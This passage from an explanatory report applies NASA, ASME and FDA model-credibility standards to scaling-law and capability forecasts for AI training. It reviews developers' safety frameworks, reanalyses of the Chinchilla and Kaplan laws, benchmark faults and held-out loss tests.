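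| II: Minor | First aid | Within normal margins | Minor, with no effect on major milestones |
| III: Moderate | Minor injury or occupational illness | Beyond normal margins, but the project can still finish | Internal delays only |
| IV: Significant | Severe injury or occupational illness | Harms the project or its full completion | Affects major milestones |
| V: Catastrophic | Permanent disability or death | Forces major cuts or cancellation | Misses the operational window |

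NASA wants each project to put numbers on these classes. In its example for cost, an overrun below 5% of the budget is minor, above 5% moderate, above 10% significant and above 15% catastrophic.

The second rating is influence, which depends on how much other evidence the decision-maker has. The next table combines NASA's five influence levels with its criticality matrix.

| Influence | Other evidence available | I | II | III | IV | V |
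|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | None | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: Significant | Ample data on similar systems, or results from another credible forecasting model | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: Moderate | Ample data on similar systems, plus either limited data on the real system or another credible forecasting model | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
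| 2: Minor | Some data on the real system, or limited data on it backed by both other kinds of evidence | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: Negligible | Ample data on the real system, or some data on it backed by both other kinds of evidence | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Red marks a clear candidate for meeting every requirement in the standard. For yellow, the project's managers and the Technical Authority decide together which requirements to follow. Green means there is no pressing reason to follow the standard.

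### Where the three forecasts fall

These placements apply NASA's definitions to a new subject, and NASA has not endorsed them.

If Forecast A is wrong, the developer wastes money. In the invented ladder from the first section, the best division of the planned run's compute is 8 billion parameters and 216 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.10. Suppose errors in the fitted constants lead the developer to use twice the parameters and half the tokens. The loss would rise only to about 2.108, but a properly divided run could have reached that loss with 15% less compute. If the run takes half of the project's budget, the mistake wastes about 7% of the whole budget, which is class III on NASA's example scale.

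The waste grows quickly with the size of the mistake. Training with four times the parameters and a quarter of the tokens would waste 46% of the run's compute and 23% of the budget, which is class V. Logs from earlier large systems give the developer a rough idea of the right ratio of parameters to tokens, so such a big mistake is unlikely and class III is the fairer rating.

Those logs also determine the influence rating. The developer has no data on the planned run, and the ladder can't count as other evidence because the forecast already uses it. It does have ample data from similar earlier systems, so influence is level 4 and Forecast A is yellow. A developer training its first large system would have no such logs, so influence would be level 5 and its forecast would be red, even though only money is at risk.

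If Forecast B is too low, the developer may finish training without a test it needs, which would delay the release. The delay would affect a major milestone, so the consequence is class IV. Influence is level 3 because the developer has ample results from earlier systems and limited results from partly trained versions of this one. Forecast B is therefore yellow. It would still be yellow if the delay stayed internal and the consequence dropped to class III.

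If Forecast C is wrong, a dangerous system gets ordinary protection and people may die, so the consequence is class V. Influence is level 5 because the safety case contains nothing else about the dangerous ability. A lenient grader might count the published scores, which the trend line already uses, as separate data on similar systems and give level 4, but Forecast C would still be red.

### Adding direct tests to Forecast C

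Suppose the developer keeps Forecast C in the safety case but also tests the finished system for the dangerous ability before release. A few quick tests would be "limited" data on the real system, which lowers influence to level 3 at best and leaves the forecast red. "Some" data lowers influence to level 2 and "ample" data lowers it to level 1, and either level makes the forecast yellow. With a yellow forecast, the developer is no longer clearly obliged to meet every requirement for it, because the decision depends mainly on the tests.

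The consequence stays in class V throughout, because if the system is dangerous and its safeguards are weak, the same people get hurt whether the developer relied on a trend line or on laboratory tests. This is also why no amount of testing turns Forecast C green.

Tests after training help only with the decision to release, because they come too late for the decision about security during training. For the security decision, Forecast C stays at level 5 unless the developer also tests partly trained versions.

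Tests also have to meet the standard in NASA's table, which asks for data on the real system *in its real environment*. A laboratory test uses the real AI system but only imitates the people and tools it will meet after release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a system's abilities as a lower bound on what it may do in real use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, add that a test rules out a dangerous task only if no system could do that task while failing the test. They think testers with enough expertise might be able to justify that condition for misuse by people, but see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which might find routes that no human would.

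Tests are least conclusive when a system is close to the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). A developer in that position may again rely on forecasts, so it should rate the forecasts' influence by how conclusive its tests were rather than by how many it ran.

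### Model risk under the ASME standard

ASME's model risk combines the same two considerations, influence and consequence. To apply it here, suppose each one is rated low (1 point), medium (2) or high (3), and the points are added. A total of 5 or 6 means high model risk, 4 means medium, and 2 or 3 means low. This scale is invented and does not come from ASME.

Forecast A has high influence, but the consequence of it being wrong is low compared with harm to people. Forecast B has medium influence and medium consequence, since a late test could leave staff using a system whose abilities nobody has properly checked. Forecast C is high on both.

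| Forecast | NASA consequence | NASA influence | NASA matrix | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | III | 4 | Yellow | Medium (3 + 1) |
| B | IV | 3 | Yellow | Medium (2 + 2) |
| C, no tests | V | 5 | Red | High (3 + 3) |
| C, release after limited tests | V | 3 at best | Red | High (2 + 3) |
| C, release after some or ample tests | V | 2 or 1 | Yellow | Medium (1 + 3) |

These ratings set targets for evidence. On FDA's example scale for test samples, Forecast A could meet a medium-risk target with a few held-out runs from the ladder. Without tests of the new system, Forecast C would probably need a statistically relevant number of frontier systems not used to fit the trend. Companies release few frontier systems, so testing the new one is probably the easier way to satisfy the standard.

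### Harm to people outside the project

NASA designed its consequence table around the crew, hardware and schedule of a space programme, but wants users to interpret the affected people and facilities broadly, including the public. The table therefore also covers people whom a dangerous AI system could harm even though they have nothing to do with its developer. A bystander's death is class V, just as an astronaut's is.

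The larger problem is that class V, the highest class, begins with a single death or permanent disability. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. NASA's table puts all of these in class V, along with a launch pad accident that kills one person.

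NASA lets projects redefine the classes and change how many there are. A developer could therefore add a class VI for mass casualties and make it red at every level of influence. Forecast C would then stay red even after extensive testing. That seems reasonable for harm on the scale of a pandemic, provided the safety case still relies partly on the forecast. If the tests are conclusive without the forecast, the developer can leave it out.

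The cost and schedule rows have a different weakness, because they measure harm against the project's own budget and milestones. A billion-dollar loss to outsiders might add nothing to the developer's costs. NASA's managers set the numerical limits in coordination with the Technical Authority, but an AI developer filling in the table alone would be deciding how much other people's losses count, so someone independent of the developer should set the consequence class.

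### Forecasts in developers' frameworks and the EU code

Anthropic and OpenAI decide whether a system has reached a danger threshold mostly by testing it. Forecasts help them choose when to test and what to prepare. This use is closer to Forecast B than to Forecast C.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, called for a six-fold buffer in scaling between the systems the company had tested and the next danger threshold. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024. It explained that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, because it could not confidently predict one with its techniques, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

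Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for informal staff forecasts of how a system would do on the same tests by the next round. Anthropic hoped to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk, which implies that it could not yet. The policy also based the timing of tests on scaling trends. It required a full assessment after a four-fold increase in "effective compute", meaning that a system had improved on relevant tasks as much as the earlier one would have with four times the training compute. It also required one after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods.

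Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, requires reports on the risks of existing systems every three to six months but imposes no general duty to forecast what later systems will do. Forecasts still matter in at least two places. One is the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic would treat as crossed if it observed or *expected* progress at double the normal rate, probably because of that automation. In its example, a normal year brings a nine-fold increase in effective scale, and a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold increase. The normal rate is itself a forecast, because it includes the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.

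The other commits Anthropic to delaying development when necessary, if it has or is about to have a highly capable system and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Meeting the second condition requires a prediction about other companies' unreleased systems, and the public evidence for that prediction is much the same as for Forecast C.

If OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that a system could pose a severe risk during development, the company will choose a partly trained version to assess under its April 2025 framework. The framework also calls for extreme caution with systems "forecasted to reach Critical capability", the higher of its two thresholds, and for extra safeguards during their development. But its main text gives no method for making these forecasts and no standard of accuracy for them. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still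 the foundation of its approach.

In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart examined Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and the plans of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found a common procedure for future systems. The developer identifies abilities that should appear before the dangerous one and tests for them. If it finds them, it stops until it has taken enough precautions. The developer doesn't have to predict a score, but the procedure only works if these earlier abilities appear soon enough for a test to detect them.

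Suppose, for example, that a developer tests at 1, 4 and 16 units of compute, the precursor appears at 5 units, and the dangerous ability appears at 12. The test at 4 finds nothing and the test at 16 finds both, so the precursor gives no warning. Tests spaced four-fold apart guarantee a warning only if the dangerous ability needs at least four times as much compute as the precursor. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a method for predicting the size of this gap, or whether there will be one. They also wrote that no track record of accurate forecasts yet existed, and that regulators should require developers to state and justify such assumptions or else halt development. Their criticism is strongest for abilities that appear suddenly. More frequent testing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

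In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI publicly summarizes how it assesses and reduces risks for the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for most of the risks covered and decides mainly by evaluation whether a system has reached one. The summary contains no forecast of when a system will reach the next tier, though the full framework may. The nearest thing to a forecast is that OpenAI records reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold.

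### Predicting too little and predicting too much

NASA's consequence classes don't distinguish between a forecast that is too high and one that is too low, but the two errors can have very different effects.

For Forecast A, errors in either direction have similar consequences. A developer that expects too low a loss may pay for a disappointing run, and one that expects too high a loss may cancel a run that would have been worth the money. If only the fitted floor E is wrong, every predicted loss is off by the same amount and the best division of compute stays the same.

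An error in Forecast B delays the release if the predicted score is too low. If the predicted score is too high, the developer pays for tests it doesn't need yet, but this is usually the less serious error because the tests will probably be useful for a later system.

The costs of overestimating and underestimating a system differ most for Forecast C. The developer pays for unnecessary precautions if the forecast is too high, but members of the public may die if it is too low. Developers already allow for this difference when they interpret tests. OpenAI has treated systems as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. It applied similar reasoning in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule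 out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming system Astra.

The same rule is much harder to satisfy when applied to a forecast. Suppose extra precautions cost $20 million and would prevent an expected $10 billion of harm if the system is above the threshold. They are worth buying whenever the chance that the system is above the threshold is more than 0.2%. If the threshold is a benchmark score of 80% and forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the predicted score has to be below about 66% before the developer can reasonably skip the precautions. A predicted score of 75% would leave a 16% chance of crossing the threshold. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, the predicted score would have to be even lower than 66%.

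## Reanalyses and audits: are the fits correct and the data sound?

A safety margin like the one in the last example works only if the forecaster fitted the equation properly and the data behind it are sound. Researchers who have redone other people's scaling laws have found faults in both the fits and the data, including in the two best-known laws in the field.

### How to verify a fitted equation

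NASA's handbook recommends verifying a model before comparing it with reality, because the comparison otherwise assumes that the model works as designed. For a scaling law, the main thing to verify is the fitting procedure. Much as the bridge engineer did with the textbook beam, the forecaster can choose some constants, use them to calculate the losses of imaginary pilot runs, and give those losses to the fitting program. If the program doesn't return the same constants, something is wrong with it.

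For example, the forecaster might take the constants of the invented ladder from the first section and calculate losses for thirty runs with different ratios of tokens to parameters. With exact losses, the program should recover all five constants. The forecaster then adds random errors about as large as the differences between repeated training runs, and refits the equation a few hundred times. If the fitted constants vary widely, the program may be fine, but the ladder is too short or too narrow to determine them. Finding this out before paying for the runs costs much less than finding it out afterward.

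A search that recovers known constants can still fail on real losses, for which nobody knows the best constants. The program searches for the constants that minimise a *fitting loss*, a single number that measures the mismatch between the curve and the pilot runs. The usual choice, which Hoffmann and colleagues made, is a Huber loss on the logarithms. It squares errors smaller than about 0.1% and counts larger ones in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. Because a search can stop short of the best constants, the forecaster should confirm that it converged and restart it from many starting points. The forecaster should also repeat the fit with a different fitting loss, such as plain squared error. If the forecast then changes a lot, it probably depends on a handful of unusual runs.

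NASA (2024) adds that when a team builds on a general-purpose software package, the grader must examine both the package and what the team built with it. Scaling-law fits commonly use a ready-made optimizer, and a mismatch between the optimizer and the problem caused the field's best-documented fitting error.

### The error in the Chinchilla fit

In 2024, Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to repeat the fit behind the Chinchilla equation. They took the data from a scatter plot in the original paper, as *Chinchilla Scaling* describes. They converted the plot to a format that lists the position and colour of every dot. A dot's position gave the run's model size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so the losses were accurate to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, left out five with unusually high losses and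 very few tokens for their model size, and fitted the same equation to the other 240.

| Constants | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 |
| Refitted | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2,085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

The constants look very different, but they give nearly the same loss in the middle of the data. For a system with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, both rows give a loss of 2.53. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants give 1.92 and the refitted ones 1.97. That gap of 0.05 is slightly larger than the 0.04 difference in loss that moved the invented benchmark score by seven percentage points.

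The Epoch team found two mistakes. First, Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting loss over their runs instead of summing it. Averaging doesn't change the best constants, but it makes the loss hundreds of times smaller, so an optimizer that stops when its improvements become tiny will stop too early. The original researchers confirmed that this had happened. Second, they rounded β to 0.28 in the paper, while comments in its source file gave 0.2849. Anyone who uses the printed value overestimates the penalty for limited data by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

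Early stopping also explains why the published uncertainty was so small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how fast the best parameter count grows with compute. The Epoch team estimated the same uncertainty by bootstrapping: they drew 240 runs at random from the 240, with repeats allowed, refitted the equation, and repeated this thousands of times. Their range was about 0.05 wide, fifty times wider than the published one. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, they calculated that the published range would have required around 600,000 runs. In the original analysis, the optimizer also stopped early on the resampled data, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and the fits appeared to agree.

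The refitted constants are also imprecise, with a standard error on B of 1,293, more than half its value. The evidence for the practical advice on tokens per parameter is stronger. At Chinchilla's scale, the original equation implied about 70 tokens per parameter and the refitted one about 20, which matches Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and the ratio they used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later varied the original methods and inputs and found that the advice held. Developers therefore had good reason to follow the advice, even though the published equation was not a sound basis for predicting a loss.

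### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

Fixing the optimizer doesn't settle which curve to use. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four published training ladders, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Meta's Llama 3 ladder, to find out how far the standard search falls short of the best possible fit, which an ordinary optimizer cannot show.

Their method first rewrites the equation so that increasing any constant can only raise the predicted losses of the pilot runs. It then takes a "box", which is a range for each constant. Setting every constant to the bottom of its range gives the lowest predictions in the box, and setting every constant to the top gives the highest. If a measured loss lies outside the range of predictions for that run, every curve in the box misses it by at least that gap. Combining these gaps gives a lower bound on the fitting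 loss of any curve in the box. If this bound is worse than the best fit found so far, the program discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the test on each half. Eventually the best fit comes so close to the lowest remaining bound that no undiscovered fit could be much better.

The standard search, run from 3,125 starting points (about as many as Hoffmann and colleagues used), produced fitting losses 2% to 180% above the minimum. Adding starting points usually lowered the loss, but on the Llama 3 ladder a search from 32 points reached a lower loss than the one from 3,125.

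Mlodozeniec and Frei then looked for other curves that fitted at least as well as the standard result, and extended them to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Even near-perfect optimization of the fit may not solve this problem. On an artificial ladder, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the minimum fitting loss differed by a factor of about 75.

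These factors look less extreme when converted to loss, because the curves are nearly flat at that scale. In the invented ladder, a 64-fold increase in compute beyond the planned run lowers the loss by only 0.15, though an error of that size is still large when predicting a benchmark score. The 1% tolerance isn't a probability, so the range doesn't indicate how likely each curve is, and it leaves out equations of any other form. The range is still much more informative than a single curve, because a forecaster who reports only the best fit hides the fact that the data don't determine which curve is right.

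### Why two scaling laws disagreed

Two years before Chinchilla, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) gave a rather different law. In it, the best number of parameters grows with compute raised to the power 0.88, compared with about 0.5 in Hoffmann and colleagues' law. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be about 440 times larger under Kaplan's law and about 32 times larger under Hoffmann's.

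Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, traced the disagreement using more than 900 training runs. They approximately recreated Kaplan and colleagues' set-up, then changed one part of it at a time, training on two collections of web text.

| Set-up | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' set-up | 0.835 | 0.864 |
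| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The output layer turns a network's calculations into probabilities for the next token. Leaving it out understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger systems and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up is the start of training, when the adjustments gradually get larger. Kaplan and colleagues' warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than some small systems should have trained in total, so those systems needed extra tokens to get past it. The last change mattered because Kaplan and colleagues processed about half a million tokens per adjustment, which left small systems with only a few hundred adjustments. Hoffmann and colleagues had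 blamed learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction of the adjustments later in training, but it had little effect on the exponent.

The quality of the fit did not reveal any of these problems. When Porian and colleagues recreated the faulty set-up, a straight line on logarithmic axes explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the best system size. The small runs were off in a regular way, so the points still fell close to a straight line, but with the wrong slope. This is mainly a failure of data pedigree. The losses were real measurements, but the small systems had trained under worse conditions than the large ones, and noticing this required knowing how the runs were set up.

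### How much tuning the small runs need

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how much tuning is needed to fit an accurate law. They fitted laws to systems of 4 to 34 million parameters after trying 4, 16, 64 or 256 combinations of training settings at each size. No law was visible with 4 combinations. A law was visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256.

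The reason is that good settings are rarer for small systems. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller system and a 73% chance for the larger. Equal effort at each size leaves the small systems worse tuned, which makes the benefit of scale look bigger than it is. The problem should be milder for a developer whose pilot systems are much larger.

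Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters and found that all of them gave reasonable laws. They looked at how well the curves predicted losses, while Porian and colleagues looked at the best division of compute between parameters and tokens, so this finding need not conflict with the effect of the output layer in the table above. The developer in Forecast A uses its predicted losses mainly to compare such divisions, so it should worry about the counting rule even if its loss predictions look good.

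Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed the wider literature in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (2025). According to Lourie and colleagues, the survey found that many scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that those based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. A usable record of a fit would include the counting rule, the warm-up, the number of settings tried at each size, the fitting loss, the starting points and any runs left out, because each has changed someone's result or could easily do so.

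### Faulty tests and contaminated scores

Forecast B needs benchmark scores as well as losses. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 (39%). That figure is slightly too pessimistic for Forecast B. They looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and counted sudden S-shaped improvements as irregular because these are hard to extrapolate. A logistic curve can follow such an improvement if the pilots are large enough to show where it begins.

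They also compared two studies that trained systems on the same collection of text and tested them on Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice benchmark. Scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in the other, where the questions had fewer answer choices. The studies differed in other ways too, so the number of choices may not be the cause. Still, a forecaster who combines scores from different sources can't assume that scores on the same benchmark come from the same test.

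The answer key may also be wrong. Suppose an AI system can answer 80% of a benchmark's questions, but the key rejects correct answers to 10% of the questions, so the system scores 72%. If the pilots were scored with the same key, a forecast based on them may correctly predict the 72% while understating the system's ability. If the benchmark's owners fix the key before the final test, the system will score 80% and a sound forecast will appear to have failed. A forecast should therefore specify which version of the benchmark it applies to.

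*Contamination* means that the training text included some of the test questions or their answers. If a system has memorised 20% of the questions and can answer half of the rest, it scores 60%. A forecast of 60% would then seem accurate, and a forecast of 50% would seem ten points too low, even though the system would get only 50% on new questions.

In its handbook, NASA calls rejecting a valid model the "model builder's risk" and accepting an invalid one the "model user's risk". It considers the second potentially the most dangerous, because when a faulty model agrees with faulty measurements, nobody has much reason to look for the errors. NASA asks teams to verify the measurements as rigorously as the model, and to keep the two sets of results separate until comparing them. For a benchmark, that would mean having someone other than the forecaster check the questions, the answer key and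 the training text before anyone compares the score with the forecast.

An audit's error rate also depends on which questions the auditors chose. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and auditors check the 100 that AI systems fail most often and find 50 of them faulty. The error rate is 50% for the audited questions, but the audit shows only that at least 10% of the whole benchmark is faulty. The benchmark's overall rate is probably well below 50%, because faulty answer keys make questions harder to pass, so faulty questions are more common among those the auditors checked.

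For Forecast C, an answer key that rejects correct answers is especially dangerous because it makes systems look weaker than they are. If the danger threshold is 80% and a tenth of the keys reject correct answers, a system that can answer 85% of the questions will score 76.5% and appear below the threshold.

### What outsiders can trace and review

The Epoch team had to recover losses from coloured dots on a plot. Porian and colleagues' work is much easier to check because they released their data, code and trained systems. With the systems, other researchers can make new measurements as well as new fits. Lourie, Hu and Cho could compare two studies on equal terms only because one group had released its systems, which let them run 200 of those systems on a different set of text.

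When a company publishes only its system's scores, outsiders can trace very little. If the company keeps the parameter and token counts secret, they have to infer the compute from clues such as the hardware and the length of training, and they can't check how large the error is. They have just as much trouble finding out whether the training text contained the test questions, or how many times the company ran the test before publishing a score.

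A developer may have better records for its own unpublished forecast than an open project would, because it has every log and can keep its fitting code under the same version control as its other software. But outsiders can't check the forecast for mistakes. The Chinchilla error went uncorrected for about two years even though the paper was very widely read, and far fewer people are looking for errors in an unpublished forecast.

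The developer can get an independent review without publishing everything. It could show the logs and code to outside reviewers in confidence and give them a dated copy of the forecast before training starts, which would also prove that nobody adjusted the forecast after seeing the result. Open projects still need reviewers, since releasing data only makes a review possible.

### Factor levels for Forecasts A, B and C

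The levels below are what a careful developer could earn under NASA's definitions. NASA did not assign them, and ordinary practice would often earn less.

| Factor | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 3 | 2, or 3 with an audited benchmark | 1 |
| Input pedigree | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Verification | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Technical review | 2, or up to 4 with outside reviewers | 2, or up to 4 with outside reviewers | 2, or up to 4 with outside reviewers |
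| Process management | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For data pedigree, the developer in Forecast A can trace every loss to a pilot run. It also has to estimate the random error by repeating some runs, and show that it tuned the small systems properly. Forecast A can't reach level 4 because the planned run hasn't happened. Forecast B adds benchmark scores, and the developer can't vouch for their accuracy until someone has checked the answer key and looked for contamination. Forecast C relies on scores that other companies produced under conditions the forecaster can't fully trace. Retesting all the systems in the same way, with error estimates, could raise Forecast C to level 2.

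Forecasts A and B have higher input pedigree than Forecast C because the developer takes their inputs from its own training plan, whereas the system in Forecast C may belong to a competitor.

All three forecasts could earn level 3 for verification, but running the standard search is not enough. For A, the developer should recover known constants, establish how close its fit is to the best one, and set a limit on how much the remaining error may change the forecast. For B, it also has to test the two fitted curves together, since NASA requires checks of the connections between a model's parts. Forecast C is the easiest to verify because a straight trend line has an exact solution, and its high verification grade means only that the forecaster fitted the line correctly.

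The level 2 grades for technical review assume a formal internal review. Adding outside reviewers would be easiest for C because its data are already public. But the review also has to be favourable, and a competent reviewer would probably object to the pedigree of the scores.

A large developer can reach level 2 for process management by formally applying its usual software procedures to all three forecasts, recording the benchmark version for B, and keeping a dated copy of every published score for C. For level 3, it would have to measure and document whether its staff follow those procedures.

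## Controlled training runs: predicting loss and benchmark scores

Once a forecaster has checked the fit and the data, the next step is a held-out test. Training ladders allow the cleanest test because the recipe stays fixed while the network size and the amount of text change.

OpenAI ran the best-known early test. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a power law with a floor, fitted to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fitted curve predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code very closely. OpenAI also used runs with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

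OpenAI rightly made these forecasts before it had the results. But it published them as points on graphs and disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its compute, so outsiders can't reproduce the fit or calculate the error with any precision. More recent tests are easier to check.

### Held-out tests of loss

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, tests several equations for predicting loss on Farseer, a published grid of 404 training runs. The runs range from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and from 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 4.1 × 10²¹ operations. The researchers sorted the runs into 14 groups by their ratio of tokens to parameters and held back the eight runs in each group that used the most compute. They fitted each equation to the remaining runs and used it to predict the loss of the 112 held-back runs. The table gives the average error as a percentage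 of the measured loss.

| Equation | 1.8–7 tokens per parameter | 10–40 | 56–158 | All 112 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic scaling law | 1.52% | 3.47% | 1.94% | 2.34% |
| Farseer law (nine constants) | 0.46% | 1.20% | 0.73% | 0.80% |
| Skaling law (six constants) | 0.45% | 0.88% | 0.42% | 0.60% |
| Separate power law for each ratio | 1.32% | 0.77% | 0.86% | 0.99% |

The basic scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues is least accurate at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, which is a problem because the usual recommendation of about 20 falls in this range. For a loss of 2.10, an error of 3.47% is about 0.07 and an error of 0.60% is about 0.01. On the invented benchmark from the first section, the larger error could lower a predicted score of 60% to 48%, while the smaller one would lower it only to 58%.

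The Skaling law adds one constant, k, to the basic law:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

With k = 1, this is the basic law, in which extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much text the system trains on. With k below 1, extra parameters help more when there is more text. Suppose k is 0.5 and the two terms in the bracket are 0.16 for size and 0.20 for text. A larger network that cuts the size term to 0.04 lowers the loss by 0.11. If more training text had already reduced the text term to 0.05, the same change in size would have lowered the loss by 0.16. Videau and colleagues used the measured losses to estimate how much size and text interact, and found an interaction across the whole Farseer grid. Their fitted values of k on Farseer's main data and on a grid of their own were between 0.31 and 0.45.

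The new equation's advantage is less consistent in longer extrapolations. Videau and colleagues also predicted seven Farseer runs with more parameters and more tokens than any run in the grid. The average error was 2.31% for the Skaling law and 2.46% for the basic law. From their own grid, which ended at 9.9 × 10²⁰ operations, they predicted three runs about ten times larger, with errors of 0.70% and 5.17%, respectively. When they fitted the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the two equations performed about equally well. A developer therefore can't assume that the best equation for someone else's ladder is the best for its own.

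A good fit inside the grid did not ensure accurate predictions for the largest runs. The basic law explained 99.2% of the variation in loss inside Meta's grid but missed the three largest runs by 5.17%.

The Farseer test also may not have been fully independent. Videau and colleagues examined the shape of the loss across the Farseer grid before they proposed an equation to match it. If they included the held-out runs, those runs influenced the choice of equation and are partly calibration evidence in FDA's terms. This may be less of a problem for the tests on Meta's own grid, but only three of those runs were far beyond the fitted range.

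Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested a scaling law for an unusual recipe that adds layers to the network partway through training. They fitted the law to runs of roughly 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of the largest fitted run. Its loss was 0.03 lower than forecast. Chen and colleagues regard this as a success, and it probably is for the purpose of choosing a recipe. It is only fair as a forecast of the loss, since 0.03 is more than 1% of any loss below 3. With only one large run, nobody can tell whether the gap is due to chance or to a fitted curve with the wrong shape.

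They also found, more importantly for a forecaster, that changing the network's design can alter the exponent. An ordinary network needed 1.55 times as much compute as the growing network to reach the same loss at 10²⁰ operations. Under the fitted laws, the growing network's advantage is 1.8 times for the 7.4-billion-parameter run and is projected to be 2.7 times at 10²⁵ operations. If a developer fitted a law to pilot runs of the ordinary network and then switched to the growing design, the forecast error would increase with scale, and held-out tests on the ordinary network could not reveal it.

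### Delphi and the 300-fold extrapolation

The longest extrapolation among the recent open tests comes from Marin, a project that publishes its training runs, code and data. Its Delphi ladder has 81 runs for fitting, at seven levels of compute from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and seven larger runs for testing. Three of the test runs used 10²¹ operations, three used 10²² and one used 10²³. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that a pre-registered forecast, recorded before the result was known, came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest run, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on about 628 billion tokens. The post *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (Held and the Marin community, Open Athena, 2026) describes the method.

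The factor of 300 compares the largest test run with the largest single run in the fit, so the 81 fitted runs together used more than 1/300 of the test run's compute. If Marin spread them evenly over the seven compute levels, the dozen or so runs at the highest level would alone have used about 1/28 of the test run's compute. The exact factor also depends on how operations are counted. Marin's nominal budgets give 333, but *Ambiguous Fits* recalculates the largest fitted run at 3.64 × 10²⁰ operations, which gives about 275.

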